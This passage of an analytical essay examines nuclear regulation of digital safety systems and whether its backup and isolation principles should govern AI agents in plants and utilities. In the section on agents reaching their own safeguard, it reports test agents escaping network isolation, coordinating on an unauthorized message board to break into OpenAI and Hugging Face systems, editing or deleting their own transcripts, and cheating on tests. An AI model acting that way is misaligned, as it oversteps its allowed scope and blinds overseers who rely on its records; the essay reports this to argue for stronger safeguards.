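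The Commission could still ask for a particular review, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, spoke in favor of the change. The NRC estimates that it would save less than $400,000 a year, according to The Vanguard USA. The committee's influence on digital policy is hard to value in dollars, but its urging led to the National Research Council study of the 1990s. The committee is a weaker check on the Commission if it reviews only what the Commission chooses to refer.

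The NRC's staff is shrinking at the same time. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reported above-normal attrition and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. Senators asked whether the push for efficiency would lead to skipped steps. In response to similar comments on the data rule, the agency said its reviews would remain independent.

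Crowell's warning is especially relevant to digital systems because flexible rules need more judgment than rigid ones. A reviewer can check fairly easily whether a plant has a separate backup, but deciding whether a risk estimate justifies leaving it out takes someone who understands the software, the plant and the limits of the risk model. If the NRC relaxes its rules while losing people with that knowledge, the remaining reviewers may approve weak arguments, or they may keep asking questions because they lack the confidence to decide. Nieh acknowledged part of this problem when he said, according to Power Magazine, that risk-informed programs could exist on paper and still be hard to use.

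### Evidence that would separate prudence from stalemate

The correspondence between reviewers and applicants would be a good place to start looking for evidence of a stalemate. If the reviewers' questions led to design changes, as they did for the EPR, the delay brought some safety benefit. If applicants kept sending documents about a design that the NRC eventually approved unchanged, the case for a stalemate is stronger. Some of those documents may have been needed to show that the design was sound all along, so someone with engineering knowledge would have to read them.

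Owners already send the NRC summaries of the changes they make under 10 CFR 50.59. Counting the digital changes for several years before and after the 2018 supplement would show whether the clarification led owners to make upgrades they had been holding back. A sharp rise in digital changes to safety equipment, without a similar rise for ordinary control equipment, would be hard to explain by economics alone. A similar comparison could be made for larger projects before and after the 2023 policy, but it would have to account for higher electricity prices and longer licenses, which could also lead owners to propose upgrades.

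The most informative records are probably unfiled internal cost estimates. An owner who studied a digital protection system and dropped it will usually have one that includes the backup and an allowance for licensing risk. Together, these estimates would show which item made each project uneconomic. If most projects were uneconomic even with the licensing allowance set to zero, the regulator was not the main obstacle. If they were uneconomic only because of that allowance, the obstacle was uncertainty that the NRC could have reduced without lowering its standards.

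Experience abroad could test the rule itself. France's 1,300-megawatt reactors have accumulated several hundred reactor-years with computer-based protection. Their records would help answer NEI's objection that a second system can add more risk than it removes, if they covered defects found in all channels, cases where a backup acted when the main system did not, and faults that the backups introduced. The French equipment differs from anything an American plant would install, and the record is too short to demonstrate a very low failure rate, but it would still be better evidence than the five American projects can provide.

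## Applying the nuclear rules to AI agents

The NRC regulates AI in power plants under the rules it wrote for other equipment. Its common-cause policy covers digital I&C in general, so an owner who put a neural network into a protection system would have to assume that the network failed in every channel at once and show that the plant could handle the failure. Whether the same approach would suit AI agents in a waterworks or a refinery depends on how agents fail and what can stop them.

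### How nuclear regulators treat AI

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. The NRC says its assessment, published in October 2024, covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet them. Southwest Research Institute, which did the assessment, found potential gaps in 71 of the guides and sorted them into eight categories, described in Nuclear Engineering International.

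| Category | What the guides assume or leave out |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | They assume that an operator or technician does the task. |
| Special computations | They give too little help in judging a calculation that uses machine learning. |
| Testing before startup | Their lists of systems to test may omit AI systems. |
| Habitability | They protect people in a control room, but an autonomous plant might need to protect only equipment. |
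| Periodic testing and monitoring | They assume that people do the routine checks. This category has the most guides. |
| Software for safety-related uses | They apply to AI but may need additions. |
| Radiation safety support | They reserve certain tasks for certified professionals. |
| Training and human factors | They do not settle whether operators should train on controls that AI runs, or when AI should hand control back. |

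Most of the regulations require only that an action be completed, whether by a person or a machine. They also rarely prescribe a method of calculation, except for models of emergency core cooling and of fracture in metal, which must be based on physics. The NRC concluded that its framework is "generally sufficient" for AI. That finding concerns the flexibility of the rules, and a rule flexible enough to allow an AI system may still give the applicant no standard for showing that the system is safe.

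Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reported that without guidance both applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete. Plant owners had the same trouble with digital upgrades before 2018. His NRC group considered nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred to start with guidance for near-term uses, such as online monitoring of equipment, and ranked new rulemaking and making no changes among the least desirable options. A year later the NRC still described guidance for particular applications as future work.

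The fullest official statement on using AI for control is the non-binding *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), which the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote together. The regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A tool that helps design a safety system can do serious harm, but engineers have time to check its output. If an AI system runs a control or protection algorithm, people may not have that time, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to contain its failure.

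The three regulators acknowledge that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that for most AI systems testing alone cannot give significant assurance. They suggest pairing AI with the simplest possible technology and using conventional equipment to limit the AI's outputs. If every output within those limits is safe, the owner can rely on the limits instead of the AI. Where conventional equipment could not contain a severe failure, they expect AI to be very hard to justify until verification methods improve.

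### AI tools in the plants today

The language models in American plants work on documents. In October 2026 IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted, according to extracts in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One of the tools, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), answers questions from industry records and finds reports of similar events at other plants. Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), released it to the fleet in August with three industry organizations. Another supplier, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 US partners. Neither company's models had any part in operating a plant.

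Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now," according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025), which covered an earlier version of the company's software at Diablo Canyon. The plant bought the software because staff were spending about 15,000 hours a year searching through records.

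Some developers are building tools to advise plant staff. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting feature that would guide staff through technical questions. PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory, monitors a plant in real time and explains suspected faults, according to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*. When that story appeared in 2025, no commercial nuclear plant was using PRO-AID.

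Companies also use language models to prepare license applications. Fission Stack's newsletter article *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* describes an Energy Department demonstration in which an AI system turned a safety analysis into 208 pages of application material in one day, a task that would typically take a human team four to six weeks. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist, and Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's head AI scientist, object in the institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) that such projects mistake the purpose of licensing. They argue that the people responsible for a plant come to understand and control its risks by writing the documents, and that a small error in them can grow into a serious one. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the institute calls on the government to prohibit all use of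 generative AI in nuclear permitting.

Engineers who use the tools reply that they check the results. In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory says that AI gets him 70 to 90 percent of the way and that the expert remains responsible. That is a fair answer if the expert checks thoroughly, but someone who reviews 208 finished pages may learn less about the plant than the team that would have written them. The objection also applies to AI in control, because the case for a backup is a licensing document too. If engineers used one model to help analyze both the main system and its backup, a single mistaken assumption could weaken both.

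### The case for copying the nuclear approach

The argument for treating AI agents as the NRC treats digital protection systems has five steps:

1. Copies of one model share flaws, so adding copies gives little protection.
2. Testing cannot show that the model's failure rate is low enough.
3. The plant therefore needs an independent, simpler safeguard.
4. Engineers can build such a safeguard.
5. The added safety is worth the delay.

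People who know the nuclear industry disagree about how much of its practice to keep, even for reactors. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safe operation of today's reactors to governance built over decades through much trial and error, training and shared information. In AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra similarly says that nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe." If they are right, another industry that copied only the rule about backups would get just part of the benefit.

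At an International Atomic Energy Agency meeting in December 2025, Rian Bahran, the Energy Department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, described AI that would speed up design and licensing and help run the plants. According to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*, one of his slides estimated less than five percent "human intervention during normal operations." Khlaaf told 404 Media that other safety-critical industries normally require meaningful human control. Guerra, who was in the audience, worried that small AI mistakes could cascade and that people would lose the knowledge they need to step in.

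### Copies at many plants

Copies of a model share its flaws, but voting among them can still reduce some errors. Two channels running the same protection software on the same input give the same answer, whereas a language model's answers vary, so some of its errors are only occasional. If an agent misdiagnoses a particular fault on 20 percent of attempts, three copies voting two out of three will misdiagnose it about 10 percent of the time. If it misdiagnoses another fault on 90 percent of attempts, voting raises the figure to 97 percent. Nuclear reviewers worry about persistent errors like the second, and for those the nuclear reasoning applies fully to AI.

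A shared flaw could also do damage beyond one plant. The three regulators warn of common-cause failure in AI systems that several reactors use. A license review normally considers one plant at a time, so it would not cover a case where fifty water utilities buy the same agent and a bad update disrupts all of them on the same morning. Utilities that had planned to borrow staff or water from their neighbors might be unable to, because the neighbors would have the same problem.

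### Evidence from continuous operation

An agent in ordinary control produces evidence much faster than a protection system, which plants rarely need. At one command every five minutes, it sends about 105,000 a year. An owner could first run the agent in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its proposed commands are not carried out, and engineers compare them with what the operators did. A hundred plants would collect 4.6 million proposals in about five months. If none were harmful, the testing formula would support a claim of fewer than one harmful command in a million.

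That claim would be too generous. Conditions in a steady plant change little from one five-minute interval to the next, so most of the 4.6 million proposals would repeat the same test. The proposals also never affect the plant, so shadow mode cannot show what the agent would do after its own mistake. And the developer would have to leave the model unchanged for the whole five months.

An agent that acts all day also needs a much lower failure rate than a system that acts once a year. If a protection system were called on as often as Turkey Point's sequencers and failed once in 1,000 demands, it would miss an emergency about once in 750 years. If an agent sent about 105,000 commands a year and one in 1,000 was harmful, it would send about 105 harmful commands a year. To send only about one every ten years, it would need a harmful-command rate of about one in a million.

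Operators can reverse many harmful commands before they do damage. A modest failure rate is also good enough for some work. An agent that sorts maintenance notes might be acceptable if it makes fewer than one mistake in 100, and 459 trials without a mistake would support that rate at 99 percent confidence. Testing is inadequate for work where even a rare error is intolerable, but that is only part of the work an owner might give an agent.

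### Harmful commands

The NRC's assessment focuses mainly on failures to act and only secondarily on spurious actions. For an agent in ordinary control, spurious actions are the greater concern. If the agent stops, the existing controllers can hold their last settings until an operator takes over, whereas a wrong command disturbs the plant immediately.

Operators took harmful action during the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Guerra and Khlaaf recount that a series of fairly small equipment failures misled them, and they then deliberately suspended their most essential safety system. An AI agent with authority to reset or bypass emergency cooling could make the same mistake. An analysis that considers only whether the cooling starts would miss that possibility.

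An agent can also issue far more wrong commands than a protection system, which can take only a few actions. An agent that can open or close 20 valves can put them in more than a million combinations, not counting the order in which it moves them, so reviewers could not examine each one. Limiting each command helps, but permitted commands can be harmful together. An agent might reduce the flow into a tank and increase the flow out, each by an allowed amount, and the tank would run dry. A level switch that stops the outlet pump when the water is low protects against every such combination, because it responds to the water level, not the commands.

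Many plants already have switches of this kind, but an agent may need more than that, because it can make a plant less safe by increasing the demands on its protection system. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, each turbine trip is followed by a reactor trip, and the protection system has to work more often than it should. If the protection system still fails once in 1,000 demands, and demands rise from one a year to five, the plant goes from one unprotected event in 1,000 years to one in 200.

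An operator can also be the safeguard if they have the time and means to check the agent. Reactor operators can memorize their logic circuits and notice when one malfunctions, but nobody can do that with a neural network. The regulators expect some operators to second-guess an AI system and others to trust it so completely that they check it only as a formality. Operators are more likely to trust an agent this much when it is nearly always right.

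An agent that can move equipment needs an independent safeguard. The NRC's standard remedy is a second system that acts when the main one doesn't, but this covers the smaller part of the danger. The larger part is that the agent might take a harmful action, and guarding against that requires devices that block or reverse the action.

### Work with no diverse substitute

Engineers can build a good safeguard when the danger depends on a measurable quantity with a known limit, such as pressure, temperature, tank level or motor speed, and the plant has a safe state to go to. The equipment is cheap compared with a reactor's backup system.

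Much of the work that makes an agent attractive is different. For example, no sensor shows that a turbine is getting too little maintenance before something breaks. The owner could let the agent add work to the old schedule but never remove any. That would be a safeguard, but it would also eliminate the savings that were the reason for using the agent. The same problem arises with an agent that diagnoses leaks or decides which repairs can wait. Only an engineer who knows the plant could replace its judgment, and an owner who bought the agent because engineers were hard to hire may not have one to spare.

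Sometimes the stakes are low enough that a substitute is unnecessary. The regulators mention glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. A machine that does this work might damage the cabinet, but that risk could be negligible compared with the radiation dose workers would avoid. Requiring a diverse backup could keep workers doing the more dangerous manual work for longer.

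### An agent that can reach its own safeguard

The NRC's assessment covers software that fails by doing the wrong thing or doing nothing. It does not usually have to consider software that finds a way around its backup, but an assessment of AI agents would, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows.

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some of their usual safeguards reduced, and had set up controls to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning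 and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes agents using an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days.

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Some also found ways to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts, which a supervisor would use to see what an agent had done. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek press account, adds that many agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack was outside the scope of the test, and nearly all of those took part anyway. According to METR's account in the same article, the trouble began after OpenAI accidentally gave some agents an impossible task.

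In nuclear terms, the incident combined two kinds of failure. The agents shared a tendency, like a design error present in every channel. They could also pass information to one another, so one agent's discovery spread to the rest, as in a cascading failure. Isolation should have stopped the spread, but OpenAI's isolation depended on software that the agents defeated.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which they were not assigned to do, while working on tasks that called for breaking into computers. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about an agent that controls a feedwater pump. But Newsbeast reports that OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, including one that involved a spreadsheet, so a plant owner cannot rule out similar behavior merely because an agent's job does not involve hacking.

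A safeguard against an AI agent therefore has to be something the agent cannot control, such as a spring-loaded valve or equipment behind a one-way isolation amplifier. A different design is not enough, because a diverse backup on the same network may share no software with the agent and still accept its commands. If the agent can write to the log that operators use to supervise it, they also need another log that it cannot change.

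People can still undo this separation. A vendor may want remote access to the interlock for maintenance, or an engineer may connect it to the plant network to save a trip. The owner would have to recheck the separation after every such change.

### Reviews that outlast the model

Developers replace their models within months. If an owner changed models every six months, it would go through six versions during a review as long as Limerick's, which took three years and three months. Guerra and Khlaaf note that the 2025 executive order gives the NRC no more than 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. Even in 18 months, the owner would go through three versions.

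Freezing the model would avoid this, but the three regulators expect AI systems to need more frequent maintenance than ordinary software, because plant conditions drift away from the model's training data. A frozen agent would become less suited to the plant, and its developer might stop supporting it.

The timing is less of a problem if the reviewers approve the safeguard and the connection to the plant instead of the model. Suppose a separate device limits a pump's speed, whatever the agent sends. Replacing the model does not change that limit, so the owner would have no reason to ask for another review. This works only for harms that the safeguard covers. If the agent's maintenance advice is itself the hazard, somebody has to evaluate each new model.

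Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on what the plant loses by waiting. Suppose a chemical plant has one serious upset every ten years and an agent would prevent a fifth of them. A three-year review would lead to 0.06 more upsets on average. Suppose also that without the safeguard the agent would cause an upset with a probability of 1 percent a year. Over 20 years that is 0.2 upsets, so the review is worth the delay if it prevents them. At 0.1 percent a year, the agent would cause only 0.02 upsets, and the plant would be better off without the review. The break-even probability is 0.3 percent a year.

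However, an owner may be unable to tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent before installing the agent. An upset that follows a rare combination of events might not appear in years of shadow operation. Caution is then reasonable if the worst upset is a toxic release, but much less so if it is a lost batch of paint. For reactors, the loss from delay was probably small because the old protection systems contributed only a few percent of the risk. A slow review does more harm at a plant with frequent accidents and tired operators, because that plant has more to gain from an agent.

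### Industries without a gatekeeper

Most infrastructure has no regulator that approves control software before an owner installs it. Under the federal process safety rule for chemical plants, for example, the owner must analyze the hazards of a change but doesn't need federal approval before making it. CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology is advisory, so no one reviews an owner's decision to ignore it.

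The nuclear industry also has a system for learning from failures, which other industries would have to build for themselves. Turkey Point's owner had to report its defective sequencers, and the NRC published the report, so other plants could look for the same mistake. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI misbehavior. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The METR and Redwood researchers got their six days of access because OpenAI agreed to it. A water utility whose agent misbehaved would have much less chance of finding out why.

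The lack of a reviewing authority weakens the case for copying the NRC's license reviews, but not the case for copying the engineering safeguards. A utility can install a level switch on its own authority, and an insurer or a customer can ask to see it. However, nuclear owners assess common-cause failures thoroughly mainly because they need approval at the end. Without that requirement, an owner who is short of money can decide that the switch is enough and never examine what else the agent can reach.

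### The five claims at each level of access

The claims about shared flaws, testing and safeguards have different force depending on what an agent can affect.

| Access | What a shared error could do | What the nuclear approach would ask for | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Mislead people who act on the agent's reports | A data link that runs only outward | A backup would cost more than it protects |
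| Advisory | Mislead operators at many plants in the same way | Readings that do not pass through the agent, and time to check them | Open-ended judgment, and operators who stop checking |
| Setpoint | Disturb the plant and call on the protection system more often | Limits on outputs, and protection that the agent cannot reach | Permitted commands that do harm in combination |
| Protection | Block or undo a shutdown or emergency cooling | A full diversity assessment and a diverse backup | Frequent replacement of the model |

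The nuclear approach fits setpoint access best because the hazard is physical, an independent protection system often exists already, and the owner can gain most of the benefit without giving the agent any authority over that system. The nuclear rules apply most directly to protection access, but there is little reason to take on the burden of meeting them. Comparing a pressure with a limit doesn't require a language model, and the regulators advise using the simplest technology that will do the job.

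Advisory access is harder to judge than its place in the table suggests. If operators accept every recommendation, the agent is in effect changing the setpoints. An owner could check for this by counting how often operators reject advice, and by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation in a simulator or under close supervision. If operators accept the bad recommendation, the owner should apply the safeguards for setpoint access.

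Some document assistants could cross the same line. A tool that only finds procedures has little influence over the plant. If it starts drafting them, its errors can be repeated every time a procedure is used, and the technician following the procedure may not know that an AI system wrote it.

### A microreactor with nobody on site

A reactor that runs without a control room raises several of these difficulties at once. In May 2026, the NRC proposed separate licensing rules for microreactors and other reactors of comparable risk. A microreactor produces a small fraction of the power of an ordinary plant, and some developers want to run several from one distant center.

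When a company runs ten reactors, each with a copy of the same agent adjusting its power, the copies normally need help at different times, so one operator at the center may be enough. But an update that introduces an error could make all ten reactors need attention within a few minutes. If each takes 20 minutes to sort out, the operator reaches the last one after three hours. A company that chose its staffing by assuming that the agents fail independently would have too few operators. Bahran's figure of less than five percent human intervention describes normal operation, so it does not apply to this case.

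The NRC's 2023 policy would let the company propose an alternative to control room backups. The company's best argument would rest on the reactor's physics. If the core shuts down by itself when it overheats, and loses its remaining heat to the surroundings without pumps, no operator has to act within three hours, or perhaps at all. A simple local device, with no connection to the agent, could drop the control rods if the temperature passed a limit or the link to the center failed.

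Tripping whenever the link fails gives the reactor a safe default, but an Arctic mine or military base that depends on the reactor for heat would want it to stay on through a brief loss of communication. The owner might then ask to let the agent carry on alone, which would remove the remote operator as a safeguard when nobody can see the plant. The local device would be the only protection left, and its reviewers would have to be satisfied that it protected against every harmful command the agent could send.

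A small reactor could be a better candidate for an AI agent than a large one if its developer can show that it cools itself. The evidence would come from heat and materials tests, which engineers know how to do, and would stay valid when the company changed the AI model.

### Reactors authorized by the Energy or War Department

According to Guerra and Khlaaf, new reactors built under the Energy Department's pilot program do not need an NRC license, because the department authorizes them itself. The NRC's policy on digital failures would not bind these projects. The department could ask for an equivalent analysis, but it is also promoting AI in nuclear plants. Khlaaf interprets Bahran's presentation as showing a concerted effort to move away from keeping people in the loop.

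A developer may later want to sell the same design commercially, which does require an NRC license. Under a final rule that the NRC issued in October 2026, the applicant can cite an earlier authorization by the Energy Department or the War Department (the renamed Defense Department) to show that the design can perform its safety functions, provided that the department tested the reactor and found that it works safely. The applicant must still explain how the earlier authorization satisfies NRC requirements and address any changes in the design, its functions, its site or the safety assumptions. The executive order behind the rule would have the NRC look only at risks that arise from the new use.

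Relying on the Energy Department's earlier work makes sense for much of a reactor. If the department has measured how the fuel behaves at high temperature, the NRC gains little by asking for the measurements again. It makes less sense for protection software, because a demonstration reactor can run for two years and need its protection system only a few times. Four demands without a failure would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than about 53 percent of demands. If the NRC treated the demonstration as having settled the question of common-cause failure, the policy would lose its main safeguard without anyone having decided to remove it.

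The developer of an AI agent would probably have replaced the model used in the demonstration by the time of the commercial application. The applicant would presumably have to report the new model as a design change, and the operating record from the demonstration would describe an agent that the new plant would not use.
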